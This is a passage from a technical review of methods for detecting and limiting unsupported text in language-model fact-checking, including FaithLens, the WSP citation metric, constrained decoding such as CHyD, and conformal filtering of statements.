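Si and colleagues built FaithLens from Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model. They had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, write reasoning, an explanation and a label for about 52,000 public training examples. They discarded an example if its label was wrong, if its explanation did not make the correct label more probable, or if it did not help with a varied set of other cases, which left about 28,000. They trained Llama on these, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored one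 point each for the correct label, the correct format, and an explanation that led a Llama 3.1 8B without this training to the correct label.

FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 across twelve tasks, including summaries, dialogue and answers based on retrieved documents. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "faithful" and "hallucinated", here on a scale of 0 to 100. MiniCheck, an earlier specialised detector, averaged 80.7, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 56.3 before training. GPT-5.2, the best general model in the comparison, averaged 86.1. Running FaithLens on 1,200 samples cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2.

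The 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is best treated as a tie. An earlier audit found that 9.1% of examples in the original benchmarks were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version, but a few remaining errors could easily reverse such a small difference. The lower cost is a more convincing advantage, since a newsroom could afford to check every sentence of every explanation.

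The averages also hide differences between tasks. FaithLens's scores ranged from 79.0 on a set of news summaries to 92.4 on its best task. It scored 82.9, the same as GPT-5.2, on Hover, the dataset of multi-step claims that Strong and colleagues also used. The Hover score is probably the best guide to how well it would do in fact-checking, where the evidence for one claim often comes from several pages.

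Si and colleagues also tested whether missing context was a problem. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the statements so that each made sense alone, FaithLens's average stayed at 86.4. This seems to conflict with the results of Xing and colleagues, where the models that judged sentences in isolation did worst. The results may differ because most of the statements Si and colleagues used were already clear when read alone, which is less true of sentences from the middle of an explanation.

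A fact-checker would also benefit from more than two labels, because "hallucinated" covers both statements that the document contradicts and statements that it never mentions. If the statement is the claim itself, the first case is "refuted" and the second is "not enough information".

FaithLens's explanations may themselves contain the kind of unsupported text it was built to detect. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate them for readability, helpfulness and informativeness, but only where the label was correct. In a comparison on 120 samples, human judges more often preferred FaithLens's explanations to GPT-4o's for helpfulness and informativeness, but not for readability. None of these ratings specifically measures whether the document supports each statement in the explanation. The training reward doesn't ensure this support either, because an explanation might lead another model to the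 right answer just by stating it confidently. Jacovi and Goldberg would call such an explanation plausible.

### Whether the cited text is enough for the verdict

Every sentence of an explanation can be true to the evidence and the explanation can still fail to justify the verdict. Dey and Collomosse (2026) study this problem for "supported" verdicts in *The Warrant Gap*, where a fact-checker's "warrant" is the text it cites. In one of their examples, the model correctly returns "supported", which counts as a success under ordinary accuracy, but the text it cites gives a different date from the one in the claim.

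Dey and Collomosse accept a warrant only if it occurs verbatim in the evidence and entails the whole claim. Their measure is the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP), in which an NLI model decides whether there is entailment:

WSP = "supported" verdicts whose warrant entails the claim / all "supported" verdicts

A "supported" verdict with no usable citation stays in the denominator and lowers the WSP score. WSP tests whether the cited text entails the claim, while FaithLens, if used to check explanations, would test whether the evidence entails the explanation.

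In these results, accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of a model's citations. On FEVER, the small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma2-9B had almost equal accuracy when asked directly for a verdict and a citation (88.2% and 88.7%), but their WSP was 68.7% and 49.7%. On DP, a dataset whose evidence comes from several retrieved documents, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 67.4% but a WSP of only 29.7%.

Some of this gap comes from the measure itself. Dey and Collomosse checked it on 2,036 "supported" verdicts for claims in FEVER and SciFact, where human annotators had chosen the evidence sentence and the correct label. By the human labels, 1,550 (76%) were justified. The NLI model confirmed 79% of the justified verdicts and 5.6% of the others. Of the verdicts it confirmed, 97.8% were justified. Its AUC was 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen justified verdict had a 92% chance of scoring higher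 than a randomly chosen unjustified one.

So the measure rarely accepts a bad warrant but often rejects a good one. It would have confirmed about 1,252 of these 2,036 verdicts, a WSP of 61%, although 76% were justified. These verdicts came from a system that Dey and Collomosse built to improve citations. When models were asked directly, the NLI model confirmed only 58.5% of their justified verdicts, so the low FEVER figures above may exaggerate the problem.

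The check also used clean evidence, a single sentence that a person had selected. DP and 5PILS, the other dataset with retrieved documents, have no comparable human labels, and Dey and Collomosse recommend an expert audit for them. They also recomputed WSP with MiniCheck in place of their first NLI model. The two rankings of systems were similar, with a correlation of 0.89, but the WSP values differed. For Qwen3-4B on part of FEVER, WSP was 71.5% with one model and 61.1% with the other. WSP is therefore safer for comparing systems than for estimating how many citations are bad.

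WSP also ignores every verdict except "supported". The Dickens claim, which the evidence refutes, would not count, however poor its alignments were. A model could raise its WSP by returning "supported" only in the easiest cases, so Dey and Collomosse report accuracy as well.

### Verbatim text that still fails to support the claim

Dey and Collomosse classify bad warrants by type of error, and most of their categories can apply even when every cited word is genuine. The simplest error is a warrant about the wrong subject. For the claim that *Oliver Twist* appeared in 1836, a model could cite "The Pickwick Papers, published in 1836", which is verbatim but concerns a different book. A related error is a warrant with the right subject but the wrong property, date or amount.

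Another category, especially important for systems that split claims into chunks, is a false combination of details that each match the evidence. Suppose the claim is that a flood closed a town's hospital in 2019. One document reports that a flood closed the hospital in 2015, and another that a flood closed the school in 2019. Every part of the claim has a match, but the event never happened. A test that checks each chunk and its alignment separately would miss the error.

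An experiment by Dey and Collomosse shows that this kind of splitting can greatly reduce accuracy. They had models divide each claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and look for evidence for each part. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on FEVER fell from 88.7% to 61.1%. Checking the result against the full claim raised it to 78.7%. When the model instead split claims into self-contained facts, accuracy was 93.3%, so the rigid categories seem to have caused the drop. Zero-NatVer's chunks are neither rigid categories nor self-contained facts, and its alignment signals pass on some information about the full claim, so the size of the effect there is hard to predict.

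Text outside a quotation can also reverse its meaning. One of the passages about Facebook describes a scam that works by "falsely claiming that shares or comments will help pay for a sick child's care". Without the first three words, the quotation is still a verbatim span but appears to endorse the scam. Token matching, span matching and an NLI model given only the span would all accept it. An NLI model given the whole passage might take "falsely" into account.

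### How often automatic measures miss invented text

The most direct way to test a measure is to add unsupported text to an explanation and see whether the score falls. *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims* (Marinov, 2025) did this with four existing measures developed mostly for summaries. It is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study, but its design suits the question well.

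The four measures work differently:

- **FactCC** classifies each sentence of the explanation as consistent or inconsistent with the evidence.
- **QAGs** turns each sentence into a question, looks for the answer in the evidence and compares the answer with the sentence.
- **UniEval** puts a yes/no question about consistency to a model trained for evaluation.
- **G-Eval** gives an LLM a list of steps and asks it for a score from 1 to 5.

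Marinov had Llama 3.1 8B write explanations for claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and added one, two or three sentences at the end. The added sentences were unrelated to the claim in one version, and on topic but unsupported by the evidence in the other. The second version is much closer to what a language model is likely to invent. The table gives the average scores on a common scale from 0 to 1.

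| Measure | Original explanation | With three unrelated sentences | With three related but unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| UniEval | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| G-Eval | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| QAGs | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

FactCC and UniEval scores fell clearly when unrelated sentences were added to an explanation, but rose slightly when the added sentences were on topic. These two metrics seem to be more sensitive to a change of subject than to a lack of support. QAGs scores hardly changed in either case. Only the G-Eval score fell when on-topic sentences were added. It dropped by 0.08, and an explanation with three invented sentences still scored 0.87.

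The way Marinov adapted FactCC may explain part of its failure. FactCC can process only a short text at once, so he divided the evidence into blocks and counted a sentence as faithful if it passed against any block. Longer evidence has more blocks, which gives an invented sentence more chances to pass. Averaging over a whole explanation also hides errors, because one invented sentence among ten supported ones has little effect on the mean.

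The four measures also disagreed with one another. All are meant to measure the same property, but the correlation between any two was at most 0.12 in either direction. G-Eval and UniEval tended to score the LLM's explanations higher than those by PolitiFact's journalists. Marinov treats this as a bias towards the style of LLMs, which is plausible. But the journalists may also have used facts that were not in the evidence given to the measure, in which case a lower score for support would be correct.

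There are other reasons not to generalise too far. Marinov ran everything on a laptop, and his version of G-Eval used Llama 3.1 8B instead of the original's much stronger GPT-4. An LLM wrote the unsupported sentences, and Marinov checked them against the evidence with a similarity score instead of human readers, so the evidence may have supported a few of them. He also did not test any detector like FaithLens, whose training examples include plausible but unsupported statements. Newer detectors would probably do better on his explanations, though we cannot tell by how much from their benchmark scores.

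## Restricting the words a model may generate

A system can also try to prevent unsupported text with constrained decoding, which rules out certain tokens while the model is writing. This requires no retraining because it changes only the step that picks the next token.

Just before that step, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score l(v), called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Let A be the set of tokens that the restriction allows at this point. Constrained decoding replaces the logits with

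l′(v) = l(v) if v is in A, and −∞ otherwise

and then applies softmax as usual:

P′(v) = exp(l′(v)) / Σ exp(l′(u)), summed over every token u in the vocabulary

Because exp(−∞) is 0, the model can never produce a forbidden token. The probabilities of the allowed tokens are rescaled to add up to 1, which keeps their proportions to one another. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes a general procedure in which a checking program tests every token at every step as a possible continuation of the text so far, so the set A of allowed tokens can change from one step to the next. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) shows that rescaling token by token distorts the model's probabilities for whole outputs.

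*ChopChop* (2025) defines such a procedure as sound if every output satisfies the restriction, and complete if every text that satisfies the restriction can still be generated. Neither property guarantees that the restriction is a good one. A procedure with both can still allow false alignments that satisfy the restriction and block good alignments that violate it.

### Three kinds of restriction

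Zero-NatVer's ban on tokens that occur in the claim but not in the evidence is the loosest of the restrictions here. In the Dickens example, it removes only "was" and "before" from a vocabulary of many thousands of words. The model can still generate words found in neither text, which explains the 12.4% figure.

A stricter rule would allow only tokens that occur somewhere in the evidence. *STOC-TOT* (Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues, 2024) uses a close variant for question answering. It breaks a question into smaller ones and answers each from a word bank, which contains the words of the evidence and the original question, minus common "stop words" such as "the" and "in". Including the question's words would be risky in a fact-checker, because the model could then present the claim as evidence for itself. Removing stop words is also odd because, taken literally, it prevents the model from writing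 "published in".

The strictest rule requires a verbatim span. The allowed set then depends on what the model has already written. If s is the span so far,

A = {v : s followed by v occurs somewhere in the evidence}

plus a token that closes the span.

ProoFVer (Krishna and colleagues, 2021) already used this rule. Its model writes each proof as one string, with brackets that switch between three sets of allowed tokens. After "{", the model can only copy the claim, continuing from where it last stopped, until it writes "}". After "[", it can start at any word of the evidence and must then follow the text until it writes "]". The next token must be an operator. To find the allowed continuations, the system stores every stretch of one to seven words in a trie, a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. Because of the seven-word limit, ProoFVer could not produce Zero-NatVer's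 alignment "Oliver Twist, published in 1837, is a novel by Charles Dickens". It would have to stop after "is a".

Constrained Hybrid Decoding (CHyD) applies the same rule without a word limit. Signé, Moreno and colleagues developed it for question answering and described it in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026).

To compare the three restrictions, suppose the model has written "Oliver Twist, published in". The second column below gives invented probabilities for the next token without any restriction. For simplicity, each year counts as one token and the model does not close the span here.

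| Next token | No restriction | Zero-NatVer's ban | Evidence vocabulary only | Verbatim span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1837 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 1838 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 1836 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0 |
| London | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Zero-NatVer's ban has no effect at this step because none of the four candidates comes from the claim. The evidence vocabulary excludes 1838 and London but makes 1836, the date of the other book, more probable, so only the verbatim rule forces the model to generate the right year.

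Even the verbatim rule forces the correct year only because the span began with the title. If the span had started at "published", the model could have generated either 1836 or 1837, since the evidence contains both "published in 1836" and "published in 1837". A system that mixes free prose with quotations could then write "Oliver Twist was [published in 1836]", which is false even though the bracketed words are copied from the evidence.

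A developer can also restrict a single type of token. *LettucePrevent*, a tool for answering questions from retrieved documents, has a version that checks only numbers. At each step it compares the most probable next tokens with the documents. Its developers report that this removed more than 60% of invented numbers with little delay. Such a check would presumably still allow a number that appears in the documents but is wrong in the answer.

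### Joining passages that are not adjacent

Strong and colleagues considered restricting Zero-NatVer's alignments to tokens from the evidence but decided against it. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* reports that the approach worked poorly when the model had to combine information from non-adjacent parts of the evidence. The paper gives no numbers, so the size of the problem is unknown.

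The Dickens claim seems to be the kind of case they mean. To check "was published before", the model needs both 1836 and 1837, which are 27 words apart in the evidence. A verbatim-span rule would clearly cause trouble here, because no short span contains both years. It is less clear why a vocabulary rule would, since the model could still write both dates in any order. The model may need something to join the fragments, such as the ellipsis in Zero-NatVer's alignment, and most evidence contains no ellipsis. Or the version they tried may have worked more like span copying than the description suggests. A vocabulary rule would also usually block the answer "None", so the model might have to align a chunk with something irrelevant.

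ProoFVer partly solves this problem. Each step of its proof contains one evidence span, but different steps can use different sentences, and the model can insert an extra step for a name that links two sentences. To test whether combining sentences helps, Krishna and colleagues compared ProoFVer with a version that saw only one sentence at a time and took a majority vote over five verdicts. Accuracy fell from 67.45% to 60.1% on the 1,960 FEVER development claims that need several sentences, but only from 81.62% to 80.73% on the others.

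CHyD goes further by letting the model close one span and open another any number of times. For the Dickens claim, it could write [The Pickwick Papers, published in 1836] and then [Oliver Twist, published in 1837]. This should remove the mechanical obstacle. The closest evidence comes from QuoteSum, a dataset of questions whose answers quote several passages. With CHyD's restriction, the share of quotations that exactly matched the reference answer rose by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points for the three models Signé and colleagues tested, while a measure of partial overlap fell slightly for all three. So the restriction does not seem to interfere when an answer needs several spans.

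However, reopening spans solves only part of the problem for a fact-checker. CHyD leaves the text between quoted spans unrestricted, so the model could quote both dates correctly and still write that *Oliver Twist* came first. A safer adaptation for Zero-NatVer would make each alignment a list of verbatim spans with no free text between them, although nobody appears to have tested this. Even that design would allow false combinations like the one about the flooded hospital.

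### Effects on the accuracy of verdicts

To see what the restriction contributes, Strong and colleagues ran Zero-NatVer with unconstrained generation. Accuracy fell on all four English datasets, by 2.82 points on average:

| Dataset | Claims | Constrained | Unconstrained | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 1,381 | 51.12% | 45.69% | 5.43 |
| PubHealth | 987 | 70.01% | 66.46% | 3.55 |
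| SciFact | 300 | 58.33% | 57.00% | 1.33 |
| Hover | 4,000 | 60.27% | 59.30% | 0.97 |

The average gives every dataset the same weight. Across all 6,668 claims, the restriction produced a net gain of about 153 correct verdicts, or 2.3%. The SciFact difference is only four claims and could easily be due to chance. The restriction had about as much effect as using ten question templates instead of one (2.79 points) and much less than the alignment signals (6.78 points).

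A plausible reason for the gain is that, without the ban, the model sometimes aligns a chunk with the claim's own words. The system would then tend to choose equivalence, which can hide a contradiction. But Zero-NatVer also constrains how the claim is split, and the paper does not specify which stage lost its constraint in the test, so the experiment may have removed both. Part of the 2.82 points could therefore come from preventing badly copied claims.

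The paper also tests GPT-3.5 on SciFact, but without constrained decoding, which OpenAI's interface did not allow. GPT-3.5 reached 53.00%, compared with 58.33% for Llama3-8B, probably a smaller model. Strong and colleagues suggest that the gap may be partly due to the lack of constrained decoding and of template weights, which they could not compute because the interface did not provide the necessary probabilities.

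Their results suggest that these two factors explain only a small part of the gap. On the same dataset, Llama3-8B lost 1.33 points without constrained decoding and 0.33 without the weights. Similar losses for GPT-3.5 would account for less than a third of the 5.33-point gap. The two models also differ in their training and in how they respond to the prompts, so comparing them provides only weak evidence about constrained decoding.

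STOC-TOT is similarly limited with closed models, because Bi and colleagues could set the logits of forbidden words to minus infinity only for the open Llama models. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they put the word bank in the prompt and asked the model to use only those words. They compared the full system with a version without the restriction on 200 questions each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, measuring exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference.

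| Model | How the system restricted words | Gain on HotpotQA | Gain on MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | request in the prompt | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |
| GPT-4 | request in the prompt | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Llama 2 13B | mask | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | mask | 2.5 points | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | mask | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |

The largest gains came from models that had no mask. With 200 questions, half a point is a single question, so the evidence that masking helped is weak. The GPT models may have gained because their prompt also asked for a direct answer without explanation, since exact match penalizes every extra word. Asking a model to use only the words in the bank also doesn't guarantee that it will. One of GPT-4's answers was "1969 to 1974", although "to" is a typical stop word and should not have been in the bank.

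Tighter restrictions can reduce accuracy. ProoFVer scored 80.23% on FEVER's development set when it could use any short span of the evidence. When Krishna and colleagues limited it to the parts of each sentence that a word aligner had matched to the claim, development accuracy fell to 79.83% and test accuracy fell from 79.25% to 77.16%. When they also fixed the claim's chunks in advance and allowed only five candidate spans for each, development accuracy fell to 77.42%. The limited versions also received less of the evidence, so missing context may explain some of the loss.

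A badly chosen restriction can make a model's output much worse. In the code-generation experiments in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), rules that wrongly excluded some valid programs reduced the share of working code by up to 97%. An evidence-only vocabulary has a milder version of this fault, since it excludes correct paraphrases.

### CHyD's test of verbatim quotation

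Signé and colleagues designed CHyD for settings such as aircraft maintenance, where a paraphrase of the approved manual may not count as following it. The model writes its answer in ordinary prose and puts the evidence in square brackets:

1. The model writes freely until it produces "[".
2. The system then finds every token that would continue the current span in at least one retrieved passage. It masks all other tokens except the closing bracket.
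3. The model picks a token from those that remain, and the system repeats the search for the next one.
4. When the model produces "]", it can write freely again and may open another bracket later.

The search uses a suffix tree, which indexes every position where a span could start. The model cannot end its answer inside a bracket. If no token can continue the span, for instance at the end of a passage, the system closes the bracket.

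Signé and colleagues present CHyD as the first system to combine free answers with evidence that the decoding step forces to be verbatim. That claim looks too strong, because *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) had already described GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that writes an answer followed by a quotation and uses constrained sampling to make the quotation match its source. Without the constraint, about 75% of GopherCite's quotations were verbatim. CHyD's format is more flexible, because the model can alternate between prose and quotation. Signé and colleagues also compare constrained and free quotation on several models.

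The comparison used four datasets:

| Dataset | Questions | Subject | Average context length | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,816 | medicine | 4.9 tokens | a sentence containing one of the answer options |
| MESAQA | 2,999 | medicine | 831.4 tokens | free prose |
| QuoteSum | 451 | general | 138.9 tokens | prose with quotations from several passages |
| SEMAeroSQuAD | 1,420 | aeronautics and space | 166.3 tokens | a sentence with a marked quotation |

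Signé and colleagues made the last dataset themselves. They took questions and answers from an existing collection and had Gemini 2.5 write a sentence around each answer. They tested the models on it twice, once with only the relevant passage and once with four distracting passages added.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Qwen3 4B, all small. In the main comparison condition, named SEMQA after an earlier method, the models were also told to put evidence in brackets, but they generated the bracketed text freely, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of the mask.

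For this study, the researchers introduced a measure called Extraction Faithfulness Accuracy (EFA):

EFA = quoted spans that occur verbatim in the retrieved passages / all quoted spans

The next table gives averages over the four datasets, without the distracting passages. In each cell, the first number is for free quotation and the second for CHyD. Exact match and F1 compare the quoted spans with the reference, and F1 gives credit for partial overlap. The next three measures assess the whole answer. ROUGE-L measures how much its wording overlaps with the reference, BERTScore measures how similar it is in meaning, and MAUVE measures how closely the answers as a group resemble human writing.

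| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFA | 84.0% → 100.0% | 63.9% → 98.5% | 87.1% → 100.0% |
| Exact match | 20.1% → 21.4% | 24.1% → 28.4% | 32.8% → 32.6% |
| F1 | 0.374 → 0.368 | 0.475 → 0.473 | 0.516 → 0.492 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.447 → 0.445 | 0.435 → 0.444 | 0.472 → 0.461 |
| BERTScore | 0.704 → 0.702 | 0.708 → 0.718 | 0.715 → 0.709 |
| MAUVE | 0.681 → 0.678 | 0.678 → 0.766 | 0.610 → 0.589 |
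| Seconds per answer | 1.30 → 2.84 | 1.60 → 3.05 | 1.34 → 2.92 |

Without the mask, 64% to 87% of quotations were verbatim, depending on the model, and the lowest single result was 37.1%, for Mistral Nemo on MESAQA. With the mask, at least 98.1% were verbatim for every model on every dataset. Average answer-quality scores barely changed, except for Mistral Nemo's MAUVE score, which rose.

Most of the improvement in average exact match comes from MedMCQA, where Mistral Nemo rose from 30.9% to 41.5% and Llama 3.1 from 33.4% to 37.9%, although Qwen3 fell from 53.3% to 51.4%. The contexts in that dataset average under five tokens, presumably because each one is an answer option. The mask therefore mainly forces the model to write an option exactly as given, which is much easier than finding evidence in a long document.

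On the aeronautics questions with distracting passages, CHyD reduced Mistral Nemo's exact match from 29.9% to 26.0% and its F1 from 0.516 to 0.390. Signé and colleagues conclude that strict extraction does not reduce correctness, which roughly fits the averages but not this case. The scores possibly fell because a model that opens a bracket and starts on the wrong words can only continue along that text or close the bracket. Fact-checkers usually retrieve several passages, some of them irrelevant, so the questions with distracting passages are probably the more relevant test.

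A high EFA is also weak evidence that a quotation is useful. NEST, an older method that copies text mainly to save time, had an average EFA between 91.3% and 99.0% but an exact match of only 4.0% to 9.5%. In one example, the correct answer was 117 and NEST copied a single digit of it, which counts as a faithful quotation because the digit is in the passage.

CHyD took about twice as long as free quotation on average. On the aeronautics questions, the mask added 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per answer with one passage and about 3.5 seconds with five. The researchers link the delay to the number of quotations, but the questions were the same in both settings, so the length of the evidence seems a more likely cause. A faster index might reduce the delay.

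### Failures that remain inside and outside the brackets

A few of CHyD's quotations were still not verbatim, apparently because of how models divide text into tokens. The mask switches on when the model produces "[" as a separate token. Sometimes the model instead produced a token such as "[S", which combines the bracket with the first letter of the quotation, so the mask stayed off and the model wrote the whole quotation freely. *Guiding LLMs the Right Way* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2024) reports that restrictions can also substantially reduce accuracy when they do not line up with a model's tokens. Signé and colleagues suggest adding dedicated tokens for opening and closing a quotation and training the model to use them.

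The model also has to decide where a quotation starts and stops, which the mask doesn't help with. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had models of 4 to 8 billion parameters copy exact passages from contracts, scientific papers and code, as well as random strings. The models typically erred by replacing a word in the middle of the passage with a plausible alternative or by copying past the end. A verbatim mask prevents the first error but not the second, because the next word of the source is always allowed. A badly placed boundary can reverse the meaning of a fact-checker's evidence, as in the Facebook example.

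Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the logit of the correct source token and that of its strongest competitor. The gap was large for most correctly copied tokens and small where errors occurred. Their system, CopyGen, adds small trained components that control when copying starts and stops and slightly adjust the logits when the gap is small. It improved exact copying by about 35% relative to the unmodified models. Because it adjusts probabilities instead of forbidding tokens, it does not guarantee an exact copy. The task was easier than fact-checking in one respect, because the instruction specified what to copy.

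A genuine quotation may also have nothing to do with the question. About a quarter of the aeronautics questions (24.6%) had no answer in the passages, and the prompt told the models to reply "No answer" in such cases. Signé and colleagues report that the mask hardly affected this ability, which is true, but the ability was poor to begin with. For Mistral Nemo with five passages, CHyD's accuracy at separating answerable from unanswerable questions was 80.1%, and it wrongly declined only 0.5% of the answerable ones. Nearly all of the errors must therefore be answers to unanswerable questions:

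(19.9% − 0.5% × 75.4%) / 24.6% ≈ 79%

The model answered about four out of five questions it should have declined. The best result for CHyD, with Llama 3.1 and one passage, works out at about 43%, and free quotation did about as badly. A fact-checker with this weakness would often return "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence is insufficient, and could attach an accurate quotation to the verdict.

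GopherCite's results also show that a verbatim quotation does not always adequately support the answer. Human raters judged its answers both plausible and supported by the quotation for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that asked for explanations. Some of the failures were implausible answers, so these percentages do not measure the quality of the quotations alone. Signé and colleagues likewise guarantee only the text inside the brackets, and acknowledge that the choice of quotation and its connection to the answer still depend on the model.

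It is uncertain how much CHyD would help current large models. In the code experiments, a complete set of syntax rules improved the results of Gemma-2-2B by 53%, but raised exact match by only 2.5% for Qwen-2.5-32B and made no real difference for an 80-billion-parameter model, which rarely made syntax errors anyway. Larger models may also misquote less often, which would leave fewer errors for the mask to correct. CHyD's tests included no large models and no task that required a model to check a claim and return a verdict.

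## Removing unsupported text after generation

Post-hoc filtering takes a finished text and deletes whatever the evidence does not support. It does not require access to the model's probabilities, so it also works with commercial models whose interfaces do not let developers mask tokens. Zero-NatVer filters its alignments this way, in addition to using the token ban.

### Zero-NatVer's deletion step

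Strong and colleagues added a filter because 12.4% of chunks still had an alignment with an unsupported token. It removes "all text that does not form sequences of tokens in evidence sentences", according to *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*. The filter is meant to ensure that the verdict uses only information from the evidence.

The paper does not give a minimum length for these sequences, and the results depend heavily on it. If the minimum is one token, the filter deletes only tokens that occur nowhere in the evidence. With a longer minimum, it also deletes evidence words that the model has rearranged, so it would probably change more than 12.4% of the alignments.

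The table shows how two possible minimum lengths would affect alignments that a model might write for the Dickens claim. The evidence contains "The Pickwick Papers, published in 1836" and "Oliver Twist, published in 1837". Each word or comma counts as one token, and a token is kept if it belongs to any matching sequence that meets the minimum length.

| Alignment before filtering | Minimum of one token | Minimum of five tokens |
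|---|---|---|
| Oliver Twist, published in 1837 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Oliver Twist, published in 1838 | Oliver Twist, published in | Oliver Twist, published in |
| Oliver Twist, published in 1836 | unchanged | Oliver Twist, published in |
| Oliver Twist, not published in 1836 | Oliver Twist, published in 1836 | nothing left |
| Oliver Twist came out in 1837 | Oliver Twist in 1837 | nothing left |
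| The Pickwick Papers | unchanged | nothing left |

The filter removes the invented year 1838 but cannot replace it with 1837. Without a date for *Oliver Twist*, the alignment no longer contradicts the claim.

Deleting "not" does more damage. "Oliver Twist, not published in 1836" is a correct inference from the evidence, although the model was supposed to copy. With a one-token minimum, the filter removes "not" and leaves the false statement that *Oliver Twist* was published in 1836. Every remaining word comes from the evidence, so the filter itself has introduced hallucinated support. If the model had written the same phrase about *The Pickwick Papers*, deleting "not" would have corrected it by luck.

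A five-token minimum avoids the reversal and removes the date taken from the wrong book. But it also deletes "The Pickwick Papers", which is a correct alignment for the last chunk of the claim. No minimum handles all six examples well, because any minimum that removes the four-token match containing the wrong date (", published in 1836") also removes the three-token title.

### What an empty alignment does to the verdict

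Filtering can leave an alignment empty, for example when the model has paraphrased everything or answered "None". Strong and colleagues do not describe how Zero-NatVer handles an empty alignment, but the rest of the system limits how it could do so.

Suppose "was published before" loses its whole alignment. The first chunk, about *Oliver Twist* being a novel by Dickens, has already received equivalence, so the automaton is at "supported". The verdict then depends on what the system does with the empty chunk:

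- **It assigns independence.** The verdict is "not enough information", whatever operator the last chunk receives.
- **It asks the usual yes/no questions with a blank in place of the evidence.** If no operator scores above 0.5, the result is again independence. If the model happens to favour "yes" for negation, the verdict is "refuted", which is correct, but the proof has no evidence next to the operator that decided it.
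- **It skips the chunk.** The two remaining chunks both receive equivalence, and the verdict is "supported", which is wrong.

Independence is the safest choice, and the yes/no questions would probably lead to it in most cases. However, one empty alignment can then cancel a sound refutation elsewhere in the claim.

Deleted text can also affect the verdict through the alignment signal, even though the filter guarantees that the remaining alignment text comes from the evidence. The model writes its free-text explanation directly after the alignment, before the filter removes any invented words. If it wrongly dates *Oliver Twist* to 1835, it will probably explain that the evidence supports "was published before". The filter then deletes 1835 from the alignment, but the keyword search still finds "supports" in the explanation, so this chunk cannot refute the claim.

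### Deleting whole statements by score

Filtering whole statements suits free-text explanations, which Zero-NatVer leaves unfiltered, because it cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by removing a "not". A program splits the explanation into statements, scores each on how well the evidence supports it, and deletes those with low scores. The threshold is hard to choose because one that is too low keeps invented statements, and one that is too high also deletes most of the supported ones.

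Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed a way to set it in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). They borrowed from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that uses examples with known answers to control how often a system makes errors. The user picks a tolerated error rate α, such as 0.1, and the method finds a threshold at which all the remaining statements are supported with probability at least 1 − α. It works as follows:

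1. Collect n responses from the same system, called the calibration set. Split each into short statements that make sense alone. A language model usually does this.
2. Give every statement a score. Higher should mean better supported.
3. Have a person or a strong model label every statement in the calibration set as supported or unsupported.
4. For each calibration response i, record Vᵢ, the highest score of any unsupported statement. If there are none, Vᵢ is −∞.
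5. Sort these n values from lowest to highest and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is the k-th value. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
6. For a new response, keep only the statements that score above the threshold. This step needs no labels.

This works because the new response also has a value V, though unknown. If the response comes from the same source as the calibration set, V is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. V is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. When it is, every unsupported statement scores at or below the threshold, so the filter deletes them all.

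For a small example, suppose a newsroom has nine labelled explanations with these values of V:

−∞, −∞, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.78

The model then writes a new explanation of the Dickens verdict:

| Statement | Supported by the evidence? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *Oliver Twist* is a novel by Charles Dickens. | yes | 0.81 |
| *Oliver Twist* appeared in 1837. | yes | 0.74 |
| *The Pickwick Papers* appeared in 1836. | yes | 0.49 |
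| Dickens wrote both books in London. | no | 0.33 |

For a target of 80%, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 0.52. The filter deletes the invented statement about London, but it also deletes the date of *The Pickwick Papers*, which a reader needs to check the order of the books. For 90%, k is 9 and the threshold is 0.78, so the filter keeps only the statement that Dickens wrote *Oliver Twist*. For 95%, k = ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, which exceeds the nine examples, so the filter deletes everything. At this target, the filter needs at least 19 labelled examples to keep any statements.

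A threshold of 0.4 would have been perfect for this explanation. But the method uses one threshold for every explanation, and that threshold has to be high enough for the worse explanations in the calibration set.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires the calibration responses and new responses to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. A newsroom would probably violate this condition if it calibrated on health claims and then checked claims about a war, or if it replaced its language model without collecting new labels.

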